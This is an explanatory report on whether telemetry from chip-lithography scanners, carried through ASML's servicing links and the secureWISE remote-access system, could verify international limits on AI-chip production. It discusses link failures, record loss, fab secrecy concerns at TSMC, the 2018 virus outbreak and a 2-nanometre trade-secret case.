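# Disconnected lithography machines and the limits of remote verification

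## Lithography scanners, their makers and the idea of checking them remotely

A lithography scanner prints circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, the thin discs that chipmakers later cut into chips. Chip factories, or fabs, run their scanners day and night, and a scanner's maker can often monitor its condition remotely over a network. This ability interests people who design international agreements on AI because, if governments agreed to limit the production of AI chips, data from the scanners might show whether a fab was printing more than it had declared. But network links fail, chipmakers restrict them to protect their manufacturing secrets, and export controls can bar a scanner's maker from serving a customer. An inspector who relied on this data would have to decide how to interpret its absence when a machine stopped sending it.

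### How a scanner prints a chip

A scanner passes light through, or reflects it off, a mask that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. Lenses or mirrors shrink the image and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The scanner prints one small field, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next. The fab then bakes and develops the coating, etches the pattern into the material beneath, strips off the coating and repeats the process for the next layer. According to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of the Dutch toolmaker's annual report for 2025, turning a wafer into finished chips takes up to six months and hundreds of steps. Each wafer returns to a scanner many times, so estimating output from a count of wafer passes requires knowing how many passes each wafer needs.

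How fine a pattern the machine can print follows from a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k₁ × λ / NA

CD, the critical dimension, is the size of the smallest structure the scanner can print. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) describes how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ covers everything the chipmaker gains by tuning the optics and the process. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use light of 13.5 nanometres. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres, about fourteen times as long. These machines, called immersion DUV, make up some of the difference with a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer, which raises NA.

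Immersion machines cannot print the smallest features of an advanced chip directly. A fab can still produce them by multi-patterning, which splits one dense pattern into several sparser ones and exposes each separately. An EUV scanner prints the same pattern in one exposure. ASML's *Our business strategy* cites a model from imec, a Belgian research centre, in which EUV takes around 20% fewer process steps per wafer.

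Advanced AI chips therefore depend on one of these two types of scanner. An agreement that covered only EUV scanners would still let chipmakers produce these chips by multi-patterning on immersion DUV scanners, the most advanced type that ASML has sold to China.

### A short list of makers

ASML is the only company that makes EUV scanners. In DUV it competes mainly with two Japanese firms, Canon and Nikon. ASML sold 327 lithography systems of all types in 2025, down from 418 in 2024 and 449 in 2023. Many of those went to fabs that make ordinary chips. A verifier, the body that checks whether the parties keep an agreement, could list each new machine.

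*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, argues that monitoring chip production is feasible because so few firms operate at each stage: three make high-bandwidth memory, one makes EUV scanners, and one, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. It adds that tracking the equipment as well as the chips would strengthen controls on fabs as an agreement's threshold was lowered. The notes to the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) list EUV scanners among the inputs worth monitoring, but acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain of its own, which already produces some notable AI chips.

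The argument works better for new machines than for old ones. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the last 30 years are still in use, and some have changed owners. A register of EUV scanners would be fairly short and come from one company's records, but a register of DUV scanners would have to begin with an inventory of thousands of machines from three makers and would need a rule for deciding which of them matter.

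### Keeping the machines running

Chipmakers run their scanners with support from the manufacturer. ASML says a stopped machine can cost its owner thousands of euros per minute. The company employs around 10,000 customer support staff, stores spare parts close to customers' machines and fills more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours. ASML's *Customer Support*, an undated careers page, gives a similar number of engineers for more than 5,000 lithography machines in the field, or roughly two per machine.

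Some of these people work inside the fab and some do not. ASML describes the work of a support engineer for EUV machines in Chandler, Arizona. When a scanner goes down, first-line engineers work on it on site while he reads its data traces remotely and coordinates the repair. If the repair needs more machine time, he has to ask the chipmaker for it, and he asks only when his data justify the request. He estimates that the local team resolves about 95% of problems, and the rest go to ASML's regional support network. Remote help can go beyond reading data. ASML's *Augmented reality to the rescue during the coronavirus pandemic* describes how, early in the pandemic, a team completed a service action at a customer's site using an augmented-reality headset that let distant colleagues see the work.

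ASML's lithography systems collect data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators. *A World-Wide-Secure-Web*, a slide deck by an ASML system engineer (Gerhardt, 2025), lists four uses for equipment data: monitoring performance, improving manufacturing and yield, predicting maintenance needs, and providing software patches and upgrades. ASML's staff can download files on a schedule or as needed, monitor performance automatically, view a machine's screen and send the machine authorized commands. They can also take control of the screen, but only after an operator approves. They connect through secureWISE, a remote-access product that ASML has used since 2005.

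ASML also seems to know, at least roughly, how heavily its customers use their machines. It attributed part of a 26.2% rise in service and upgrade sales in 2025 to heavier use of lithography tools by certain customers. A verifier would want much more detailed usage data.

The vendor can observe its scanners only while the service relationship lasts, though. ASML warns investors that customers may do more of the servicing themselves or hire other firms, and that export controls may limit what it can provide. A fab that learned to maintain its own scanners would have much less reason to keep them connected to ASML.

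### Comparing reports with declarations

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. For scanners, each party declares its fabs, the scanners in them and the planned output. The covered scanners automatically send data on their activity (telemetry), such as how many wafers they have exposed. The verifier then checks whether the telemetry is consistent with the declarations.

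A hypothetical fab declares 30,000 wafers a month, each of which needs 20 EUV exposures. Its scanners should report about 600,000 wafer passes, plus an allowance for test wafers and rework. ASML specifies its NXE:3800E scanner at 220 wafers per hour, so one machine running nonstop for 30 days could make at most 158,400 passes, and four could just about do the declared work. If the fab owns five scanners, and four report 600,000 passes between them while the fifth sends nothing, the fifth may have stood idle all month or may have printed the EUV layers for up to about 7,900 more wafers, roughly a quarter of the declared output. A gap in one machine's records can therefore weaken the check considerably, even when every other machine reports faithfully.

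A count of passes also leaves out what the scanner printed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that surveillance and inspection of fabs might, for example, enforce a maximum number of chips or a rule that the fab makes only authorized designs. Wafer counts help with the maximum, but to check designs, the verifier would need to know which masks the fab had loaded, which is close to the information chipmakers most want to protect. Multi-patterning complicates even the count, because a DUV fab needs more exposures than an EUV fab for the same layer.

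The vendor's position would also be awkward. ASML built its links to service customers' machines, and it depends on those customers' trust, but under an agreement it would be passing evidence against them to the verifier. The verifier might prefer to put its own counter on the machine, but it would then have to stop the fab from tampering with it.

### Four conditions of a link

What the verifier receives depends on how the scanner connects to the outside, and four conditions cover most cases.

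- A continuous connection carries data all the time, without anyone opening it for the occasion. The round-the-clock performance monitoring that Gerhardt describes is an example.
- A gated connection is a network path that the fab controls and can close, and often the fab opens it only on request. A vendor's engineer who wants to operate a scanner's screen from afar, and has to wait for the operator's approval, is dealing with a gate.
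- An air gap is the absence of any network path between a system and the outside. To get a log file out, someone has to copy it onto a drive and carry it through the door.
- A connection cut by an outside decision is one that neither the fab nor the vendor chose to end. If a government revoked the licence under which a vendor supports a fab, the vendor would have to disconnect, and the scanner could go on printing.

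One scanner can be in two of these conditions at once, with monitoring data sent on a schedule while remote control requires approval. A continuous connection that passes through a firewall the fab manages is in effect a gated connection that the fab has chosen to leave open.

People often say "air-gapped" when they mean "gated", which describes a network that blocks the internet by default but lets approved sessions through. If the fab agreed, a gated network could send a verifier a short daily summary without new wiring. With a true air gap, the verifier would have to send people to the fab or accept data that someone else had carried out.

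It also matters who can restore the link. The verifier can reasonably hold a fab responsible for leaving its own gate shut, because the fab can reopen it. But the fab cannot restore a connection that a foreign government has ordered the vendor to cut, so that loss of contact is not evidence about the fab's conduct, even though the verifier loses just as much data.

### What silence can mean

When the data stop, at least three quite different things may have happened at the fab.

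In a link loss, data stop arriving, although the machine may still be recording them locally. For example, if a network gateway breaks on Monday and is repaired on Thursday, the scanner keeps printing and writing its logs, and three days of records arrive together after the repair. The verifier receives the records late but complete, assuming nobody altered them in the meantime.

Record loss is worse than link loss because repairing the network does not recover the data. The data never existed or no longer exist, for example because someone switched off the logging or a disk failed. A link loss can also become a record loss if the machine's storage fills up and new entries overwrite old ones before the connection returns. The full stream from 100,000 sensors and actuators would fill a disk far sooner than a count of exposures, which is one reason for a verifier to ask for very little data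 and insist that the fab keep it for a long time.

The third possibility is that the scanner has stopped, for maintenance or lack of orders, and has no production to report. This would be innocent, but the verifier most fears that the machine is running unobserved. A powered-down scanner, a broken gateway and a wiped disk can all show a remote verifier the same blank screen.

Other evidence can sometimes distinguish them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes satellite imagery and electricity monitoring as ways to confirm that a whole fab has shut down. Neither would easily show that one scanner had stopped in an otherwise busy fab. For that, the verifier would probably need a power meter on the machine itself. Service records could also help. Because downtime is so expensive, a fab normally has a broken scanner repaired and often orders parts, so a long stoppage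 with no record of either would need explaining. The reason might be ordinary, such as too few customer orders or the fab now doing its own repairs.

A heartbeat is a cheaper aid. It is a short message that a machine sends at fixed intervals to show that it and its link are working. If a scanner sends one every minute, whether or not it is printing, the verifier can tell a powered-on but idle machine from a dead connection, because the heartbeats continue while the wafer count stays the same. If the heartbeats stop, the verifier knows within minutes that something has changed, but cannot tell from this alone whether the machine lost power or the link failed. Steady heartbeats also do not prove that the wafer count has not been falsified.

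A verifier could set an alarm to go off whenever the heartbeats stop for longer than an agreed period. A false alarm is one triggered by something other than a violation, such as the broken gateway. An alarm's usefulness depends on the number of false alarms and on the base rate, which is how often violations occur among all the machines watched. If one scanner in a thousand is involved in a violation in a given month, the base rate is 0.1% per month. If innocent outages are much more common than that, most alarms will be false, even if the alarm never misses a real violation.

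## secureWISE: how a fab lets its vendors in

A fab buys machines from dozens of vendors, and many of them want a connection to the machines they service. The fab would have dozens of connections to secure if every vendor supplied its own, and each vendor would have to run a different system for each customer if every fab imposed its own. secureWISE, which dates from the early 2000s, needs only one connection per fab and one per vendor. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE Balancing Security and Access in Semiconductor Manufacturing* describes it as a neutral intermediary, without which each side would have had to decide whether to accept the other's system despite worries about viruses, misuse and the safety of equipment and staff.

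According to SEMI's *Jurgen Zijlstra*, a profile of an ASML support specialist, ASML had been looking for a remote connection since 1999 and introduced secureWISE to its customers in 2005 or 2006. Gerhardt lists all of ASML's equipment as supported, so ASML can reach any of its machines this way if the fab agrees, though some fabs may not. PDF Solutions, a Californian company that sells data-analysis software to chipmakers, now owns secureWISE, which it bought for $130 million (PDF Solutions 2025).

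### The route of one file

A scanner's log of its day's work starts on the fab's isolated production network, which links the machines with one another and keeps them off the internet. Swanson (2025), in *secureWISE & Cybersecurity in Semi*, describes the rest of the route. A scheduled job copies the file through a firewall to the secureWISE server, which the fab administers. The server sits in a buffer zone between this firewall and a second one, so nothing passes directly from the machines to the outside. The file waits in a staging area while antivirus software checks it, then passes through the second firewall into serviceNET, a private network with eight hubs around the world. From there it goes through the vendor's own firewall to ASML.

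Two layers of encryption protect the log file on serviceNET, one around the tunnel and one around the exchange between its two ends. They stop an outsider from reading or changing the log in transit, but they don't show that it was accurate when it reached the server. A verifier worried about tampering would want the scanner to sign the log digitally before anyone at the fab could access it.

The fab and PDF Solutions share responsibility for the server. According to PDF Solutions' *Annual Report (Form 10-K)* (2026), the company either ships an appliance it owns or supplies software that the fab installs on its own hardware. In both cases, PDF Solutions maintains the server and typically updates the virus definitions daily. The fab decides who may connect, but a faulty update could disconnect a whole site even if no one at the fab had changed a setting.

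The fab can stop the log at almost any point before it leaves the building by cancelling the scheduled job, withdrawing ASML's permission for that machine, changing a firewall rule or unplugging the server. Swanson also lists restrictions on file transfers by directory and by individual file, so a fab could withhold one kind of log, and ASML would see ordinary traffic apart from the missing files. The server also automatically quarantines any file in which it detects malicious code. If it mistook a harmless log for a virus, the gap would look the same from outside as if the fab had withheld the log deliberately.

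A scanner may not keep its logs until a lost link is restored. PDF Solutions' *Secure Remote Access to Semiconductor Equipment* advertises to fabs an automatic job that moves data from a machine to a repository and then erases the originals, because a full disk can crash the machine. After a week of failed transfers to a verifier, the only copy of that week's logs might be in the fab's own repository. If the fab kept its files carelessly, those logs could be lost.

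### What a vendor can do over the connection

Five services matter for a scanner, and the fab can set limits on each of them separately.

| Service | What it gives the vendor | How the fab can limit it | What silence suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| File transfer | Logs from the machine; software updates to it | Approved folders and files only | A fault or a closure, if the transfer was scheduled |
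| Performance monitoring | Pages from the machine's own web server | Predefined pages only | A fault or a closure, if the checks are automatic |
| Screen viewing | A live picture of the machine's display | Allow, deny, or require approval at the machine | Usually nothing |
| Remote control | Use of the machine's computer | Allow, deny, or require approval at the machine | Usually nothing |
| Approved commands | Replies to diagnostic and status checks | Commands on a fixed list only | Usually nothing |

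The last two services, remote control and approved commands, carry very different risks. Remote control lets an engineer elsewhere do much of what a person at the machine's computer could do, which is why ASML's sessions require an operator's approval. Approved commands come from a short list written in advance. Swanson describes them as generally passive, meaning the engineer requests information and the machine returns it. A fab that would never allow remote control might well accept these commands, and they would be enough for a verifier to read a wafer counter.

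Swanson also shows an optional link to the fab's manufacturing execution system, the software that tracks wafers through the factory. With this link, the fab could base a vendor's access on what the machine is doing, for example by allowing remote control only while the machine is out of production. The same diagram lists monitoring wafer starts, the number of fresh wafers entering production, as a use of the data. This is close to what a verifier would want, but Swanson presents it as a selling point and names no fab that shares the number this way.

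### Regular collection and episodic access

*Secure Remote Connectivity in Semiconductor* (Abegglen, 2025), a presentation to PDF Solutions' users, divides secureWISE into two parts. One automates file transfers, which start at set times or when an event occurs. The other, which Abegglen calls episodic, lets an engineer open a session to troubleshoot a machine, fetch a log or install an update, and close it when the work is finished.

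Only the timed transfers are much use for an alarm that goes off when data stops arriving. PDF Solutions tells vendors that they can collect log files daily from all their machines worldwide. If ASML expects a file from a scanner at two o'clock each morning and none comes, it knows the same night that something has gone wrong, but not when. The connection may have failed at three o'clock the previous morning, just after the last successful transfer, so a fault can go unnoticed for almost a full day. A verifier who wanted to know within minutes would need a heartbeat as well as the daily log.

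A transfer triggered by an event is harder to interpret, because no file arrives if the event never happens. For example, a scanner set to send a report after each fault sends nothing while it has no faults.

Episodic access gives a verifier even less evidence. A month without a session may mean that the scanner had no trouble, that the fab's own technicians fixed it, or that the vendor sent someone in person. Two of ASML's services, file transfer and performance monitoring, can run automatically or only when an engineer requests them. A verifier can therefore infer little from the fact that a scanner "has file transfer" unless it also knows whether anyone has set up a schedule.

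### How many fabs it reaches

In February 2025 PDF Solutions said the network had over 100 vendors and over 190 fabs. By December Abegglen claimed more than 300 manufacturing locations and tens of thousands of machines, and the annual report gives the same number of locations for the end of the year. These are the seller's own figures. The later count includes plants that test and package chips after a fab has finished the wafers, which probably explains part of the apparent growth of more than half in ten months. Even so, PDF Solutions' *Addressing Semiconductor Cybersecurity Challenges Through Industry Standards and Secure Frameworks* describes the 300 locations as 300 fabs.

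The more useful number for an agreement on AI chips is secureWISE's share of the fabs that process 300 mm wafers, the size used in advanced chipmaking. Swanson's slides of June 2025 give the number of connected 300 mm fabs as both "more than 190" and 138, which cannot both be right. The correct figure is probably 138, because the February announcement gave 190 as the total for semiconductor fabs of any kind. That figure is also consistent with Electronics Maker's *Telit Celebrates Its 100th Connected 300mm Semiconductor Fab* (2017), which reported a claim by secureWISE's owner at the time that it had connected its hundredth such fab and so reached 98% of the market.

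The February 2025 announcement claims only "over 90%" of 300 mm fabs. If that figure and the 138 are both correct, the world had at most about 153 such fabs, of which at most about 15 had no secureWISE server. But ILS Technology (2013), which owned the product before PDF Solutions, was already claiming over 90% twelve years earlier, so later press releases may simply have repeated the phrase. On an earnings call about the second quarter of 2026, the chief executive of PDF Solutions (2026) said the product was available in "virtually all" of these fabs.

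A server in a fab also doesn't mean that every machine there is connected. Swanson describes an American foundry with over 550 connected machines across six fabs. That averages about 90 per fab, which is probably well short of the total in a high-volume fab. None of these counts separates out the lithography scanners, or the scanners that send data on a schedule, so a verifier would need to get both numbers from ASML or the fabs.

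### The argument over refusing access

Abegglen spent much of his presentation arguing against fabs that refuse remote access, which is odd if the coverage claims are even roughly true. He calls "Remote Access Isn't Possible" the industry's most enduring dogma. The reasons he hears for it are that the connection is unsafe, that company policy forbids it, or that the fab allows it only to a few privileged vendors. He traces the belief to security scares in the early 2000s, when each vendor wanted its own inbound connection, and says the rules then hardened while the technology improved.

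The last of the fabs' reasons may explain the oddity. A fab can have a secureWISE server, and so appear in PDF Solutions' count, while turning away most of the vendors who want to use it. A count of connected sites would not show these refusals, because they would apply to individual vendors and machines. Abegglen doesn't say how many fabs refuse, and a survey of fabs by someone without a commercial interest would be more useful here than another coverage figure.

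His main argument is that refusing vendors remote access makes a fab less safe. Data and software still have to move, so people carry them on USB drives, email them or set up unofficial connections that nobody monitors. A single governed route that scans every file for viruses and logs every session is safer. It is also faster, because a vendor's expert can look at a broken machine without traveling to the fab.

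This argument is persuasive for fabs that ban the official connection but tolerate unofficial ones, and much weaker for a fab that bans both, scans every drive at the door and pays for engineers to travel. Such a fab accepts longer repairs in exchange for fewer ways in. That may be a sensible trade for a foundry such as TSMC, which holds its customers' designs as well as its own methods. The argument therefore depends on how well the fab enforces its own ban, and Abegglen offers no data on this.

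Other evidence partly supports the cautious fabs. Cisco (2023), which sells remote-access products, warns that remote connections to critical equipment give attackers more targets, and that a badly built one can lead to a breach. SEMI's *From Static Compliance to Operational Proof*, a post from the industry's trade association, argues that fabs need to confirm a machine's secure configuration again after remote maintenance, so a remote repair may still leave the fab with some checking to do. PDF Solutions advertises more than 20 years without a breach, but it tells investors in its annual report that it is often a target of cyberattacks and cannot patch every vulnerability in its systems. Those warnings are standard for a software company, but a fab's security manager would read them too. Replacing a hundred separate connections with one also means that a single flaw could affect all hundred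 vendors.

PDF Solutions and its customers have financial reasons to weigh the risk in this dispute differently. The company charges for each connected machine and for the volume of data, so it loses revenue with every refusal. The fab bears nearly all the loss if a recipe leaks, while the vendor gets some of the benefit of easier servicing.

Intel is the best example of a large chipmaker that appears to have accepted the seller's view. On the closing slide, Abegglen announces a global rollout at Intel, says that Intel is standardizing on secureWISE, and invites equipment suppliers who want remote connectivity there to get in touch. An Intel speaker discussed fab cybersecurity at a PDF Solutions summit two months earlier, so the two companies were evidently in close contact. Still, the announcement comes from the company selling the connections, and the slide gives no dates, sites or number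 of machines.

In 2017, everything RF's *Telit IoT Solutions Allow Remote Access to Equipment in Over 100 Semiconductor Fabs* reported that every major foundry and every major company that manufactures its own chips used secureWISE. But the Intel slide shows that Intel, which is one of those companies, was still rolling the product out eight years later. "Used" can evidently mean anything from a few machines at one site to a company-wide standard. Vendors at Intel can choose between three packages, and the one that sounds cheapest is called "Base Episodic". A vendor who bought only that package would presumably have a working connection but no regular flow of data, so a verifier would learn almost nothing from an absence of data.

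### How often the service itself fails

PDF Solutions reports an overall availability of 99.904% for the secureWISE server and "a KPI of 98.5%", which may be the minimum it aims for. It does not define either figure or give the period it covers. Over a year, 99.904% would mean about eight and a half hours of downtime for each server, and 98.5% would mean about five and a half days. Across 190 fabs, a verifier could expect an average of 0.2 servers to be down at any moment at 99.904%, and nearly three at 98.5%.

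Even the better figure is probably optimistic for the whole route, because it covers only the server, and the log also depends on the scanner's computer, the production network, two firewalls, the tunnel, serviceNET and the vendor's own systems. It presumably also excludes times when the fab deliberately closed the connection. Nor does an average show how the downtime is distributed. Eight and a half hours might be a single outage or a hundred five-minute interruptions, and an alarm that waits an hour before sounding would go off once in the first case and never in the second.

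Better records may exist. PDF Solutions' *secureWISE*, a summary of a support talk from October 2025, mentions a status page for customers and a formal procedure for finding the root cause of problems. If an agreement gave a verifier access to these, the verifier could check whether a dozen scanners had disconnected because their shared server was down, without relying on the fab's word. Fabs can also buy a redundant server, which should make such outages rarer, but a verifier could not assume that every site has one.

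### What a verifier could take over

If the coverage figures are roughly right, most advanced fabs already have a server at the edge of the production network, with antivirus checks that the fab's security staff have accepted and permissions set file by file. Swanson's diagrams show outsiders other than the vendor on the same system, including companies that design chips for a foundry to make. Instead of building its own network, a verifier could in principle join as another subscriber, with permission to receive one small file a day listing the wafer passes of each covered scanner. This would be far less access than fabs already grant to ASML.

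The server's activity log would be just as valuable. It records who did what and when, down to individual file transfers. If it also recorded changes to permissions, a verifier could tell whether a fab had withdrawn access or its connection had broken. Someone would have to keep a copy outside the fab's control, since the fab administers the server and might own the hardware it runs on.

The verifier could not rely on the connection staying open, because secureWISE does not guarantee this. PDF Solutions sells the system to fabs on the basis that they can refuse access, and a fab may have good reasons to do so at any time. It might suspect a virus, replace a firewall, dispute a repair bill with a vendor or tighten its rules after a customer's audit. It might disconnect a machine it seldom uses, since there is a fee for each one. The other companies on the route can also end the connection.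 PDF Solutions reports that American export rules have already led it to decline some customers' renewals, though it does not name the products or the customers.

An agreement could limit this freedom by requiring the fab to announce a closure in advance, give a reason, keep the logs and reopen the connection within a fixed time. The verifier could then treat an unannounced closure as a breach. But the fab would be giving up some of the control that led it to accept the server. The agreement would also need an exception for emergencies, because no security manager will wait for permission to disconnect a machine that may be infected. A fab with something to hide could claim the same exception, and the verifier would have to investigate to tell whether the emergency was real.

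## TSMC: what a foundry isolates and why

TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and many of those firms compete with one another. In May 2024 one of its senior vice presidents said that it made 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI systems, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). If he was even roughly right, nearly every company selling these chips relied on the same manufacturer as its rivals and had to trust TSMC to keep details of its next product from them. TSMC therefore has reasons to restrict a scanner's connection even if it isn't hiding its output.

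### What a scanner's log gives away

For each wafer, a detailed log might record which mask the scanner loaded, how large a field it printed, how much light it applied, where it set the focus and how far it shifted the pattern to line it up with the layer beneath. The mask and field size describe the customer's product, while the light, focus and alignment settings describe TSMC's process.

TSMC normally uses each mask only once per wafer, so the number of passes with one mask roughly equals the number of wafers it is making of that product. If a log shows 5,000 passes a month with a certain mask, and each wafer has room for 60 of the customer's chips, the customer is building about 300,000 chips a month, before defects. A competitor who saw the log would know this, possibly months before the chips went on sale, because production is so slow.

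The process settings would interest other chipmakers more. They can buy the same scanners from ASML, but TSMC's engineers found their settings through long trial and error, and those settings help determine how many chips on each wafer work. ASML deals with all of these companies. In an article on the website of Singapore's economic development agency, EDB, ASML's chief executive described spending several months with customers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States. A vendor's engineer who remembered what had worked at TSMC could help a rival without meaning to.

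ASML says it cannot access its customers' proprietary data, according to the Taipei Times. How reassuring this is depends on what counts as proprietary. The health of the light source is ASML's responsibility, but an engineer diagnosing a weak source may also need to see how much light each layer receives, which is part of TSMC's recipe.

TSMC's precautions cover much more than its scanners. Its investor page, *Information Security*, lists certifications that cover mask data, mask making, wafer production and scrapped wafers, which can still carry a customer's pattern. A committee of senior managers reviews the rules on proprietary information every quarter.

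A verifier could avoid much of the problem by asking for less detail. If a scanner prints a dozen products, a competitor could learn very little about any of them from one daily total. If the scanner works for only one customer, though, the total would reveal that customer's volume. The verifier also could not separate AI chips from phone chips in that total without a count of passes for each mask, which would expose each customer's volume again.

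### The virus outbreak of August 2018

TSMC also has to protect its machines from malicious software. On the evening of 3 August 2018, a virus began to spread through its computer systems and fab tools in Taiwan. Two days later, TSMC (2018) said that someone had made a mistake while installing software on a new tool, and that the virus spread once the tool was connected to its network. A spokesperson said the tool had arrived with the virus already on it, according to the trade publication Manufacturing Dive. These accounts can both be true if the staff who installed the tool didn't check it properly before connecting it.

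Manufacturing Dive identifies the virus as a variant of WannaCry, which had spread around the world in May 2017. WannaCry copies itself from one Windows computer to another through a flaw in the software that shares files, without anyone having to open anything. Microsoft had released a fix more than a year before the outbreak at TSMC, but a fab often cannot keep its machines up to date. Lin and Chung explain in *A Baseline of Security for Fab Equipment Standards* that most production equipment lasts more than 20 years, so its operating system may no longer receive updates. Cutting such machines off from the internet protects them only until someone connects an infected machine to the same internal network.

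TSMC had recovered about 80% of the affected tools by two o'clock on Sunday afternoon. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, announced a full recovery on Monday, according to DigiTimes' *Virus incident to affect less than 2% of 3Q18 revenues* (2018). The disruption to production therefore lasted roughly three days. Manufacturing Dive reports that it took three days to reach 80%, which conflicts with TSMC's timetable and probably confuses the 80% recovery with the full one.

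Bloomberg's *iPhone Chipmaker Works to Recover After Getting Hit by Computer Virus* (2018) reported that the outbreak came as TSMC was increasing production for Apple's next iPhones. TSMC first estimated that the outbreak would reduce its third-quarter revenue by about 3%, and Wei lowered this to less than 2% the next day. Manufacturing Dive cites a later TSMC report that put the losses at nearly $84 million. This figure isn't comparable to the revenue estimates, because TSMC expected to make the delayed shipments in the following quarter. An interruption during lithography or etching may also damage thousands of wafers, according to Manufacturing Dive, which values a wafer of high-end chips at $20,000 or more.

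A verifier watching TSMC's scanners that weekend might have seen machines in several fabs stop reporting within hours of each other. Engineers call this a common-cause outage, in which one failure cuts off many machines at once. Uninfected scanners would also have stopped reporting if TSMC had closed its outside connections to contain the virus. With only the loss of contact to go on, the verifier could not have distinguished the outbreak from a coordinated attempt to hide production. TSMC's announcement and the late deliveries to its customers would have shown which it was, but only after a couple of days.

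The effect on scanners is unclear, because TSMC did not say how many tools the virus reached or whether any were scanners. It said the outbreak had not compromised data integrity or confidential information. A future outbreak might do more damage to a verifier's records, since technicians sometimes clean an infected computer by erasing its disk. The verifier would then lose both the connection and any logs the fab had not copied elsewhere.

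### SEMI E187

TSMC responded by tightening its control over what enters a fab. Together with ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute, it led the group that drafted a security standard for chipmaking equipment, which the trade association SEMI adopted as SEMI E187. Lin and Chung, both of ITRI, wrote in 2020 that the main route of attack was a compromised device that suppliers, employees or contractors brought in. TSMC had seen this happen two years earlier. Their article sets out four areas that the draft covered:

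- **Operating system.** The fab should be able to get security updates and technical support from the supplier during the warranty period.
- **Network security.** The machine has to support secure transmission, and the supplier has to explain how to configure it safely.
- **Endpoint protection.** The supplier scans the machine for viruses and known weaknesses before shipping it. The fab must be able to run protective software on it and control who logs in.
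- **Security monitoring.** The machine keeps security logs that let the fab work out what happened and when.

In 2023 TSMC wrote the standard into its purchasing contracts and began checking all four areas before new equipment could enter its fabs. Two Taiwanese equipment makers, Gallant Precision Machining and Contrel, were the first to pass an independent check. By November 2022, TSMC had already assessed 639 suppliers' own security and counted more than 7,000 improvements to key security issues, but about a third of the suppliers still fell short of its top grade.

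The purchasing rule works slowly because it applies to new equipment. A machine TSMC bought in 2022 could still be running in the 2040s. For older machines, the company has to rely more on other defences, including firewalls that stop a virus from spreading between tools and between fabs. Such firewalls might have contained the 2018 outbreak even after someone connected the infected tool.

E187 also suggests that a secure fab does not have to be disconnected, which matters more to a verifier. The draft called for secure network transmission, which would be pointless on a machine with no network, so the standard was evidently written for fabs that connect their equipment. The outbreak only weakly supports Abegglen's argument for remote access, because the virus came with a machine that TSMC had bought and would have had to install even with a remote-access product.

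A counter that a verifier attached to a scanner would be a new device from an outside supplier. TSMC would presumably insist on scanning it for malware, updating it and controlling who could log in to it, which would be reasonable after 2018. The verifier would have to let TSMC inspect and protect the counter without giving the company a way to change the count. Using the scanner's existing records would avoid the extra device. If the security logs that E187 requires also note when the network connection fails, they could help a verifier check the fab's explanation for a gap.

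### The theft of 2-nanometre secrets

Checking machines for viruses does not stop people from copying secrets. In July 2025 TSMC told Taiwan's authorities that an internal investigation had found irregularities. The case that followed came to involve Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that supplies TSMC with equipment.

Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) gives the prosecutors' account. Chen Li-ming had worked on production yields at TSMC before he joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary. Between 2023 and 2025 he repeatedly asked former colleagues for confidential information, including secrets about the etching equipment in TSMC's advanced 2-nanometre process. He wanted Tokyo Electron to use the information to evaluate and improve its own machines and win more orders from TSMC.

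According to *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news outlet 快科技, Chen met the colleagues in restaurants and private homes, where they logged in to TSMC's database remotely and he photographed the screen with a phone. He obtained more than ten documents this way. Investigators later also found TSMC secrets in the subsidiary's cloud storage, including material on manufacturing technology below 14 nanometres.

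Tokyo Electron fired an employee over the case and said it was cooperating with the investigation, Fortune (2025) reported. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison and three other former TSMC employees to six, three and two years. It also gave an employee of the subsidiary a suspended sentence and fined the subsidiary NT$150 million (about $5 million). Prosecutors had argued that the company failed to supervise Chen adequately. The subsidiary decided in May to accept the judgment, according to Lee's *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling* (2026). On 30 July the Supreme Court rejected the appeals of Chen and the engineer sentenced to six years, making both sentences final, Focus Taiwan reported in *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* (2026).

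Chen's case shows why a supplier's employee might want a fab's process data. The stolen documents covered how a customer used the kind of equipment his employer sells in its process, and a vendor's telemetry can cover much the same subject. A fab therefore has good reason to ask what else a vendor could learn from each log it requests for a repair. The case is not evidence that maintenance engineers steal secrets or that a service connection leaked any, because Chen worked in marketing and got his material from TSMC's own staff.

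The case also shows that an air gap around the machines can achieve little on its own. The secrets were in a database that TSMC's employees could open from outside the fab, and a firewall could not stop anyone from photographing them with a phone. An inspector who visited a fab because it had no live link could carry a phone too, so replacing telemetry with inspections would leave TSMC with much the same worry about secrecy. The agreement would need rules about what inspectors could see and bring inside.

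### Can ASML switch TSMC's scanners off?

In May 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC had ways to disable TSMC's EUV scanners if China invaded Taiwan. In the version the Taipei Times carried, the claims about a remote shutdown all come from unnamed sources. They said that ASML could force a shutdown remotely as part of the regular servicing and updates the scanners need, and that it had reassured Dutch officials about this ability. They added that the scanners would quickly stop working anyway without ASML's spare parts. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment.

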